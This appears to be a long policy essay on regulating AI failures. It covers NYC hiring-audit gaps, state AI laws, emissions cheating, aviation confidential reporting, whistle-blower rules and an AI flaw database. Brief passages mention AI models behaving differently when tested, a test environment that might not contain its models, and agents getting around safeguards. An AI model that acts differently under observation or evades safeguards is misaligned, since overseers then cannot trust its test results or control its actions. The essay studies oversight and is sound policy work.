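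There is some evidence that employers withhold bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of that benchmark. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios before the students began their search.

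Selective posting can badly distort the public record. If 100 employers run audits and 50 get a low ratio, but only five of those 50 post it while the other 50 employers all post theirs, a researcher will find 55 audits and conclude that 9% of tools have a problem, when the actual share is 50%.

The evidence for discretion is more direct. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. The two explanations are hard to separate, because an employer that fears the result of an audit has good reason to decide it doesn't need one.

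### What the published audits leave out

A posted audit gives the number of applicants as well as the number selected, so readers can work out a selection rate, which they can't do with most records of AI failures. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. They had to search because the city kept no public register, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

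In 53% of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This figure counts audits, while the earlier study's nine in 386 counts individual ratios. The 13 distinct reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of such reports would contain at least one that low. The larger study is therefore not good evidence that employers had become more candid.

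Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditors left those people out of the ratios. Suppose a tool advances 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.9, but another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.6, if the tool rejected them all (a selection rate for women of 45 / 150 = 0.3), to about 1.27, if it advanced them all (95 / 150 = 0.63).

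Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits that reported how many people had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this case is unrealistic because it assigns all the unknown applicants to one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Even under that assumption, the published ratios can't rule out a problem in many of the tools.

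Auditors may also pool data from several jobs, or even from several employers that use the same tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) objects that the city's guidance ignores the difference between a pooled ratio and a ratio for each position. An invented example shows why this matters:

| Job | Women advanced | Men advanced | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 |
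| Receptionist | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Both jobs | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

The pooled audit looks perfect, although the tool steers women away from one job and men away from the other.

Some audits contained no information about real applicants. The law allows test data if there aren't enough real data, and 16% of the reports used them. Gerchick and colleagues found that some auditors had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores don't systematically favour any group, so almost any tool would do well in such an audit.

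For tools that score applicants, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% learns little from this, because two groups can have equal shares above the median but very unequal shares in the top 5%.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts, who described how employers' attitudes add to these gaps. Some clients had never collected data on sex or ethnicity and concluded that their tools therefore couldn't be biased. One auditor said it would be easy to pick rows of a client's data that gave excellent results, but wouldn't do it. Software vendors often had the necessary data, but the law didn't require them to share it.

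### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the department.

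The choice of companies may have mattered more than the quality of the reviews. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the 32 names came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with posted audits. The city therefore checked only employers that had published something. An employer deciding whether to post a poor result could reasonably conclude that posting made an inspection more likely.

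Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, say the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. But the department relied mainly on complaints, and applicants rarely know enough to complain. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violators without relying on complaints.

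That may change under new leadership. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. More inspectors could catch employers that hide their use of a covered tool. They could do much less about an employer that arranges its hiring so that the law doesn't apply.

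### Colorado removes its duty to assess

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies both to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out impact assessments of high-risk systems. The legislature repealed the act before it took effect, so companies never had to produce the assessments.

The replacement is Senate Bill 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

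The new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), instead gives individuals more information. A company must tell people when an automated tool will materially influence an important decision about them, such as one about a job, a loan or housing. If the decision goes against them, the company must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language within 30 days. People can then correct wrong data, ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and request a human review where commercially reasonable.

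A rejected applicant can't tell from her own notice whether the tool treats women worse than men. But the notices could help her lawyer, because applicants who learn the tool's name can discover that the same one rejected them all. Without the notices, they might never know a tool was involved.

Developers must also tell the companies that use their tools about "known limitations" and known harmful uses. The word "known" weakens this duty, because a developer that never tests for bias has no known bias to disclose. Discrimination remains illegal under older laws, and Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) explains that the act divides fault between developers and users in discrimination cases. Colorado therefore still prohibits discriminatory outcomes but no longer requires the assessments that might have shown when a company was causing them.

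Illinois has also banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026. Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe duties to notify workers, but these notices, like Colorado's, don't show how a tool treats each group.

### Texas protects companies that test

Texas has tried to make testing safer for companies. Its AI law, in force since 1 January 2026, bans developing or using an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate". Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) adds that a disparate impact (another name for adverse impact) isn't enough by itself to prove intent. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through testing, feedback from others, or an internal review while substantially complying with a recognised risk-management framework. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a problem before suing. Only the state can sue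 under the law, and penalties reach $200,000 for a violation that the company can't fix.

In principle, the defence should encourage testing by making it less risky to have a record of the results. In hiring, employers will rarely need it, because the law requires intent and a test that shows a tool disadvantages women seldom shows that anyone intended it to. Suppose a Texas employer tests its tool and finds an impact ratio of 0.6 that nobody intended. It probably hasn't broken the Texas law, so it doesn't need the defence, and it would be equally safe if it had never tested.

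The defence also covers only actions under the Texas law, so an applicant could still use the same test results in a federal discrimination suit. It doesn't require the company to report what it found, so the state may never learn of a failure even if the company's tests revealed it. The original bill would have required employers to carry out impact assessments, according to K&L Gates' *Pared Back Version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), but lawmakers removed that requirement. The final law also overrides local rules on AI, so a Texas city can't require published audits as New York did.

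A testing defence should matter more where unintended discrimination is illegal. California's employment rules have included such a defence since October 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *Texas Passes AI Governance Law*. An employer there can be liable for a ratio of 0.6 that it didn't intend, so evidence of careful testing has some value to the employer.

### The EU's ban on intimate images

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the ban covers systems designed for these purposes and systems that could foreseeably and reproducibly create such images because they lack reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards.

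The safeguards test gives developers a reason to look for failures. A developer whose image generator produces a banned picture will want to show that its filters were effective, which is hard to do without having tested them. Ignorance is also a poor excuse, because the developer is judged on what was foreseeable. Testing leaves a developer worse off if it finds a hole in its filter and doesn't close it, but if it does close the hole, the record helps its case.

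Texas has a much narrower rule on the same harm, which bans developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing unlawful sexual deepfakes. The ban would probably not cover a general image generator that readily undresses people in photographs, because the generator has other purposes. The EU rule could make it illegal if its safeguards were inadequate.

Outsiders can check this kind of outcome more easily than bias in hiring, because they don't need the developer's records or thousands of applicants. A researcher could upload her own photograph to an app and see whether it creates a nude image. Because she would have consented, the image wouldn't itself be the banned result, but it would show what the system can do. The ban is only days old, so regulators haven't yet shown how they will judge safeguards.

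### Permission to look for bias

European companies have had an extra reason not to measure discrimination, because EU privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity. The AI Act originally made an exception only for suppliers of high-risk systems, when they needed the data to detect and correct bias. The amendment that introduced the image ban also extended this exception to AI systems and models more generally. To use it, a company must show that the data is strictly necessary, consider synthetic or non-sensitive data first, limit access, and delete the data promptly.

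This removes an obstacle, since nobody can calculate an impact ratio by ethnicity without knowing or estimating applicants' ethnicity. But Orrick points out that the change creates no obligation to look for bias. A company worried about what it might find can choose not to use the permission, though it can no longer blame privacy law so easily. The Act's separate duties on high-risk hiring tools won't apply until December 2027.

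### Passing the test without meeting the standard

Even compulsory measurement can fail if a company knows exactly how the authorities will measure. Volkswagen's diesel cars had to meet a precise American limit on nitrogen oxides, and they passed the official laboratory test. Their software detected the test from signs such as a steering wheel that didn't move, and switched the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

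Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the gap in 2014 by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, then admitted the deception in September 2015 after regulators threatened not to approve its next models. Years of official test results had been worse than no evidence, because they made polluting cars look clean.

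Anthropic's figures on test awareness suggest that an AI model may behave differently under test without anyone having programmed it to. Employers can influence an audit's result by simpler means. Suppose a tool advances 39 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, for a ratio of 0.78. If the employer advances one more woman, the ratio reaches the four-fifths benchmark of 0.80. The employer can then reject her at an interview that the audit doesn't cover. Wright and colleagues warn that the benchmark encourages this kind of behaviour, although they couldn't tell whether any employer had done this.

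A pass mark in Local Law 144 would have made the audit results matter more, but also more tempting to manipulate. Regulators could reduce the temptation by choosing, without notice, which period and jobs the audit covers, and by following applicants to the final hiring decision. Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software would have been much less useful if the authorities had regularly tested cars on the road.

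### The case for outcome rules

Despite these weaknesses, outcome rules have an important advantage over procedural rules because they target the harm itself. An employer can complete every required form and still use a tool that rejects qualified women. American law has banned discrimination in hiring since 1964, and it applied to AI tools without being rewritten. The law also lets an employer fix the problem in whatever way works, including by dropping the tool.

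A clear limit on outcomes also gives outsiders a reason to run their own tests. The first federal settlement over discrimination by hiring software, in 2023, concerned a tutoring company whose software automatically rejected older applicants. According to the government's complaint, one woman was rejected, applied again with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and got an interview. She did this without access to the company's data, and the government could act on the result because age discrimination was already illegal.

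In correspondence audits, researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in one detail, such as the applicant's name. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) argues that audits of automated hiring should use this structure. Because everything relevant to the job stays the same, a difference in results is good evidence that the changed detail caused it, whereas an impact ratio can also reflect real differences between the people who applied.

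Small differences take many applications to detect. If a tool advances 25% of applicants with men's names and 20% with women's names, the ratio of the two rates is exactly 0.8. A researcher would need roughly 1,100 applications of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual significance level. Few employers have enough vacancies for such a test. With direct access to software that many employers share, a researcher could run it in an afternoon, but that access would normally require the vendor's permission.

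## Confidentiality, immunity and independent investigation

Lawmakers could give researchers the access that vendors refuse, promise not to punish people who report failures, keep the reports confidential, or send in investigators who work for neither the company nor the regulator. Any of the four regulatory designs can include these provisions. The provisions tend to produce fuller reports, but they can also mean that fewer people read the reports or make it harder to hold a company responsible.

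### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), United told its own pilots about the near miss, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

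The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting programme in 1975 and soon asked NASA to run it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA did this because pilots were unlikely to trust the agency that could punish them. According to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, the FAA provides the money and the legal protection, while NASA receives and analyses the reports.

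The legal protection is a limited immunity, and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out its conditions. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it to NASA within 10 days, the FAA may still find that a violation occurred, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence. A pilot who drifts below an assigned altitude therefore has good reason to report it. The immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or conduct that reveals incompetence, nor does it cover anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

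NASA can also follow up reports before making them anonymous. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter for more detail. NASA then removes all identifying information, returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name, and destroys the original.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA now says it usually receives more than 10,000 a month and has received more than 2.3 million in total. Analysts have sent more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports, to organisations that could fix a hazard. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge a marking that pilots could miss in bad weather. Anyone can search the public database, but it holds only some of the reports. InvestigateWest reported in an older article that staff had the resources to process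 and publish only 20% of the reports received.

The database is useful for finding hazards but unreliable for measuring them. The FAA warns that nobody verifies most of the reports, that some reporters may play down their own mistakes, and that many people never report at all. Even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. Reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic had grounded many aircraft, so the drop isn't evidence that flying became safer.

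Copying the system doesn't guarantee reports. NASA runs a similar one for American railways, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 companies took part, and that some left because they thought it was ineffective.

The FAA's promise of immunity matters to pilots because they could lose their licences. An AI engineer usually has no licence and is more likely to fear dismissal, a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement or the loss of company shares. A similar scheme for AI would have to protect engineers from their employers, which the FAA's immunity doesn't do.

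### The privilege for patient-safety records

American hospitals have a different kind of protection, and outsiders have learned much less from it. Under a 2005 law, a hospital can send reports and analyses of medical errors to a patient safety organisation, which helps its members learn from them. HHS's *Understanding Confidentiality of Patient Safety Work Product* explains that this material is generally privileged and confidential, which means plaintiffs can rarely obtain it in discovery. The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record, so an injured patient can still sue.

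The law also created a national network of databases where these organisations could pool their reports, but few contribute. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a review by the US health department's inspector general, found that only three had sent data in 2022, although 44 said in a survey the following year that they worked with hospitals. The three supplied 200,110 reports, while one organisation told the reviewers that it alone collects 500,000 a year.

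Hospitals don't have to submit data, and those that do often have to convert it to another format and get little useful analysis in return. Many also doubt that their reports will stay confidential. Some fear that the health department, which runs Medicare, would use the reports against them. State inspectors have asked for privileged material, and state courts disagree about what the law covers. NASA can reassure pilots by destroying the records that identify them, but a hospital has to trust that a future judge will uphold the privilege.

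The privilege does have some benefits. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report errors if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports, and some people HHS OIG interviewed said the law had encouraged hospitals to take part. Individual hospitals have improved as a result. But little of what they learned has reached anyone else, and the privilege can't help with errors that nobody records. Hospitals' own systems missed 49% of the harm that reviewers found among Medicare patients.

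HHS OIG made four recommendations. According to HHS OIG, by March 2026 the department had clarified how it protects the data and promoted ways to involve patients. The department had not yet aligned the programme with its other safety work or adopted newer technology for combining data.

### Investigators who don't assign liability

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the Ford crashes, can recommend changes but can't fine anyone or issue regulations. Federal law also bars both sides in a lawsuit for damages from using the board's accident report, including its conclusion about the cause. The bar doesn't cover its investigators' factual reports, so a victim's family can use the measurements and logs in them but has to find its own expert to say who was at fault.

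Manufacturers and operators usually take part in the investigation because they know the machinery. Wei and Heim attribute the companies' cooperation partly to the board's lack of regulatory power and its insulation from politics. Taking part also gives companies access to information about the accident. The drawback is that a company with a stake in the result helps establish the facts, although the board writes the conclusions.

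The NTSB's investigation of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 shows what this method can reveal about an AI system. The board reported that the car had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but that its software kept changing how it classified her. Uber hadn't designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The board also criticised the company's safety culture. Other developers could read these findings and check their own cars. The investigation didn't prevent prosecutors from charging the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

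No permanent body appears to do the same for AI models in general. The METR and Redwood inquiry into the Hugging Face breach came fairly close, but OpenAI chose the investigators and agreed the limits of their work. The NTSB chooses its own questions and can issue subpoenas. An AI equivalent would be best suited to investigating a few serious events each year. A full investigation often takes a year or more, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. These investigations would also reveal little about how often smaller failures occur.

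### A comparison of nine industries

Wei and Heim examined American reporting systems for nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system along seven dimensions. The table compares NASA's system with California's SB 53 on those dimensions.

| Dimension | NASA's aviation system | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Mainly accountability |
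| Who reports, and to whom | Anyone in aviation, to a body that doesn't regulate it | Developers, and any member of the public, to a state emergency office |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety and security |
| How far the danger has progressed | Mostly hazards and near misses | Mostly actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Compulsory for developers |
| Anonymity | Confidential, then anonymous | Confidential, but the state knows the developer |
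| Action after a report | Alerts, research and a public database | State review and an annual summary |

Most industries collect reports of near misses through the same system as reports of harmful events. Near-miss reporting is usually voluntary, and researchers broadly agree that people who report their own near misses should not face punishment for it. Compulsory reporting generally covers only severe harm, so industries use voluntary channels to learn about everything else. The FAA alone has at least eight such channels, for groups such as pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers.

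Voluntary channels do not replace a duty to report. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database come from manufacturers that have to file them.

The comparison suggests that different bodies should receive different kinds of reports. Regulators usually receive the compulsory ones because they can act on them. Bodies without enforcement power are better placed to receive confessions and reports of near misses. They may also be more willing to ask for these reports, since a regulator may fear that a large number of them will make its own work look bad.

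Separate reporting channels can multiply paperwork. In cybersecurity, 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. A single contact point can avoid this problem. The Coast Guard runs one that forwards reports of oil spills, rail accidents and other emergencies to the right agency.

Wei and Heim are unsure whether the aviation model would work for AI. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information, and the AI industry has almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other programmes. Wei and Heim also deliberately chose industries with well-established reporting systems, so their comparison can't show how often such systems fail or whether their benefits exceed their costs.

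### Protection for whistle-blowers

SB 53 protects employees whose job at a frontier developer is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer can't retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it.

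In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) object that SB 53 protects warnings about a danger only if it reaches the law's catastrophic threshold. The threshold doesn't apply to reports that a developer has broken SB 53, but a developer can have a serious failure without breaking it. To be protected under SB 53, an OpenAI employee who wanted to tell the state about the dormant German wiki would have had to argue that the messages on it pointed to a catastrophic danger. California's general whistle-blower law would have protected the employee only if they reasonably believed that the company had broken another law.

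The EU protects a wider group of people. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the EU's 2019 whistle-blower directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The directive covers contractors and former employees as well as current staff, whatever their role. The AI Office has had a confidential reporting channel since November 2025. But the directive protects people who report a breach, so it gives little help to someone who has discovered a danger that the Act doesn't address.

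US federal law has the same gap for most private employees. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security, public health or public safety, even if nothing illegal has happened. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither appears to have become law.

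Sayidali and colleagues point out that the standard has protected federal employees for decades. If it had applied to AI, it could have covered someone who warned the government before July that OpenAI's test environment might not contain its models. They say it is unclear whether current law would have given that person any protection.

Legal protection from dismissal may not be enough if an employee's wealth depends on staying silent. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

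### Permission for outside researchers

An outside researcher who tests an AI product may break its terms of service, which often forbid requests that would show whether a safeguard works. The company could then close the researcher's account or sue. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies offer two safe harbours for good-faith research that follows rules on disclosure. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue over such research, and the technical one is a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for it.

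A year later, Longpre and a larger group proposed a procedure for reporting flaws found in such tests. A researcher would describe the flaw on a standard form and send the form to the developer. A coordination centre would forward it to other companies whose products might share the flaw, because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may also defeat a competitor's, and the researcher may not know which products are built on the same model. The group borrowed the idea from software security, where researchers commonly give a company time to fix a weakness before they publish it.

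AI companies have mostly decided for themselves whether to protect outside researchers from legal action. Some developers promise not to sue over security research, but these promises don't always cover tests for bias or harmful advice. No general US safe harbour for AI safety research appears to be in force. If one covered hiring software, a researcher could submit thousands of matched applications to a vendor's tool without first asking the vendor.

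### Starting with flaws and security incidents

The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or H.R. 9333, is a bill that would create a national database of AI flaws. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced it on 18 June 2026. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously, but neither chamber appears to have passed it. A similar bill cleared the same committee in the previous Congress, according to the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross, but it never became law.

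The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) assigns the database to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and doesn't regulate AI companies. The amendment defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not harm follows. The database could therefore include many of the near misses that SB 53 excludes.

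For incidents, the bill would only have NIST bring together companies, researchers and others to assess whether voluntary tracking would be useful and worth its cost. NIST would report to Congress within three years.

Like NASA in aviation, NIST is independent of enforcement, but the bill doesn't provide the immunity that the FAA gives. It also doesn't keep reports confidential or stop plaintiffs from using them in court. In the testing model, a company that reports its own flaw would still suffer most of the harm from having it on record. Outside researchers have less to lose from an entry in the database, so they might become its main contributors, but the bill doesn't give them a safe harbour either.

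The Office of Rep. Deborah Ross presents the bill mainly as a way to address security vulnerabilities, which fits McGregor's advice that governments start with AI security incidents. McGregor welcomes the bill's voluntary approach and thinks governments could move on to other safety incidents once they have the staff and experience. He also asks governments to label the early data as AI security incidents, so that nobody mistakes it for a record of all AI harm.

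Security is a practical place to start, and a scheme of this kind could have covered the Hugging Face breach, but it would miss biased hiring tools and chatbots that encourage self-harm. Security practices may also be a poor fit for other AI failures. Security teams limit what they share because describing a weakness can help an attacker, and they can often patch the weakness. Wei and Heim note that AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model, and that people need to share information about them to learn from them. If officials build the system around secrecy, they will have to relax that secrecy when they extend the system to other harms.

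### Who gets to read the reports

Keeping failure reports secret can increase their number and still leave most people knowing less. Suppose an authority would receive 100 reports a year if it published them in full and 400 if it kept them secret. With secrecy, its staff would learn from four times as many failures, but other developers and researchers would learn from none. If it published anonymous versions and companies then sent 300, outsiders would have three times as many reports as under full publication, each with less detail. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI.

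Removing names works in aviation because thousands of pilots could have written any one report. Removing a frontier developer's name would rarely hide its identity, because there are so few such developers. Anonymous publication is more promising for hospitals, employers and other businesses that use AI, because there are many of them. For frontier developers, officials could combine several similar incidents into one description of the common cause, though readers would not see the sequence of events in each case.

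A second possibility is to let approved researchers read the full reports under a duty of confidentiality. They could compare developers and publish general findings. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets vetted researchers request data from the largest online platforms, and the American patient-safety law allows disclosure for approved research. The US health department's inspector general thinks the department could use that exception more. The main weakness is that other people can't check the researchers' conclusions. Whoever approves the researchers could also exclude critics, so a company shouldn't have that power.

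Delaying a report's release protects the company while a weakness is unfixed and still makes the report public later, which suits security flaws particularly well. California's public-records exemption has no end date, but a law could require publication once the company has fixed the problem, or after two years unless officials explain why the danger persists. Delay does less to reassure a company that fears lawsuits, because plaintiffs may still have time to sue when the report comes out. It also leaves other users exposed until then.

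HHS OIG suggests a fourth approach, in which each hospital runs the same query on its own records and sends only the result. A regulator could similarly ask each AI developer how many times its agents got around a safeguard per million tasks. The companies would keep their logs, and the public would get rates based on a common definition. An independent party would have to check samples of the logs, because otherwise a company that logged little would report a misleadingly low rate.

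### Protecting the report without excusing the harm

Immunity can weaken accountability. If a company can keep a document out of court by sending it to a particular office, it has a reason to send its most damaging documents there. Experts at one patient advocacy group told HHS OIG that hospitals may likewise be using the privilege to avoid responsibility for substandard care. HHS OIG didn't establish whether they were right.

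Lawmakers can reduce this danger by protecting the report while still letting people sue over the harm. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, plaintiffs can't use a company's report to the government as evidence or obtain papers that the company wrote solely to prepare it. But they can still sue over the attack and demand logs and emails that the company created for other reasons.

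In the testing model, such a rule lowers R and leaves qL almost unchanged. The company in the earlier example didn't test when R was $20 million. If $12 million of that came from the chance that plaintiffs would use its report, the rule lowers R to $8 million. The value of testing rises to 0.1 × (30 − 5 − 8) = $1.7 million, which is more than the test costs, so the company tests. It still has a reason to build a sound product, because victims can still win damages.

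Victims lose something when a company's own analysis is protected, because it may be the clearest explanation of what went wrong, and a family may be unable to pay an expert to reconstruct it from logs. How much they lose depends on whether the company would have written the analysis without the protection. That is a good reason to give the strongest protection to voluntary reports and to records of near misses and internal tests, which companies can most easily avoid producing. The case is weaker for reports of deaths and serious injuries that a company has to file anyway. The 2022 act also protects compulsory reports, while the FAA's immunity does not cover accidents.
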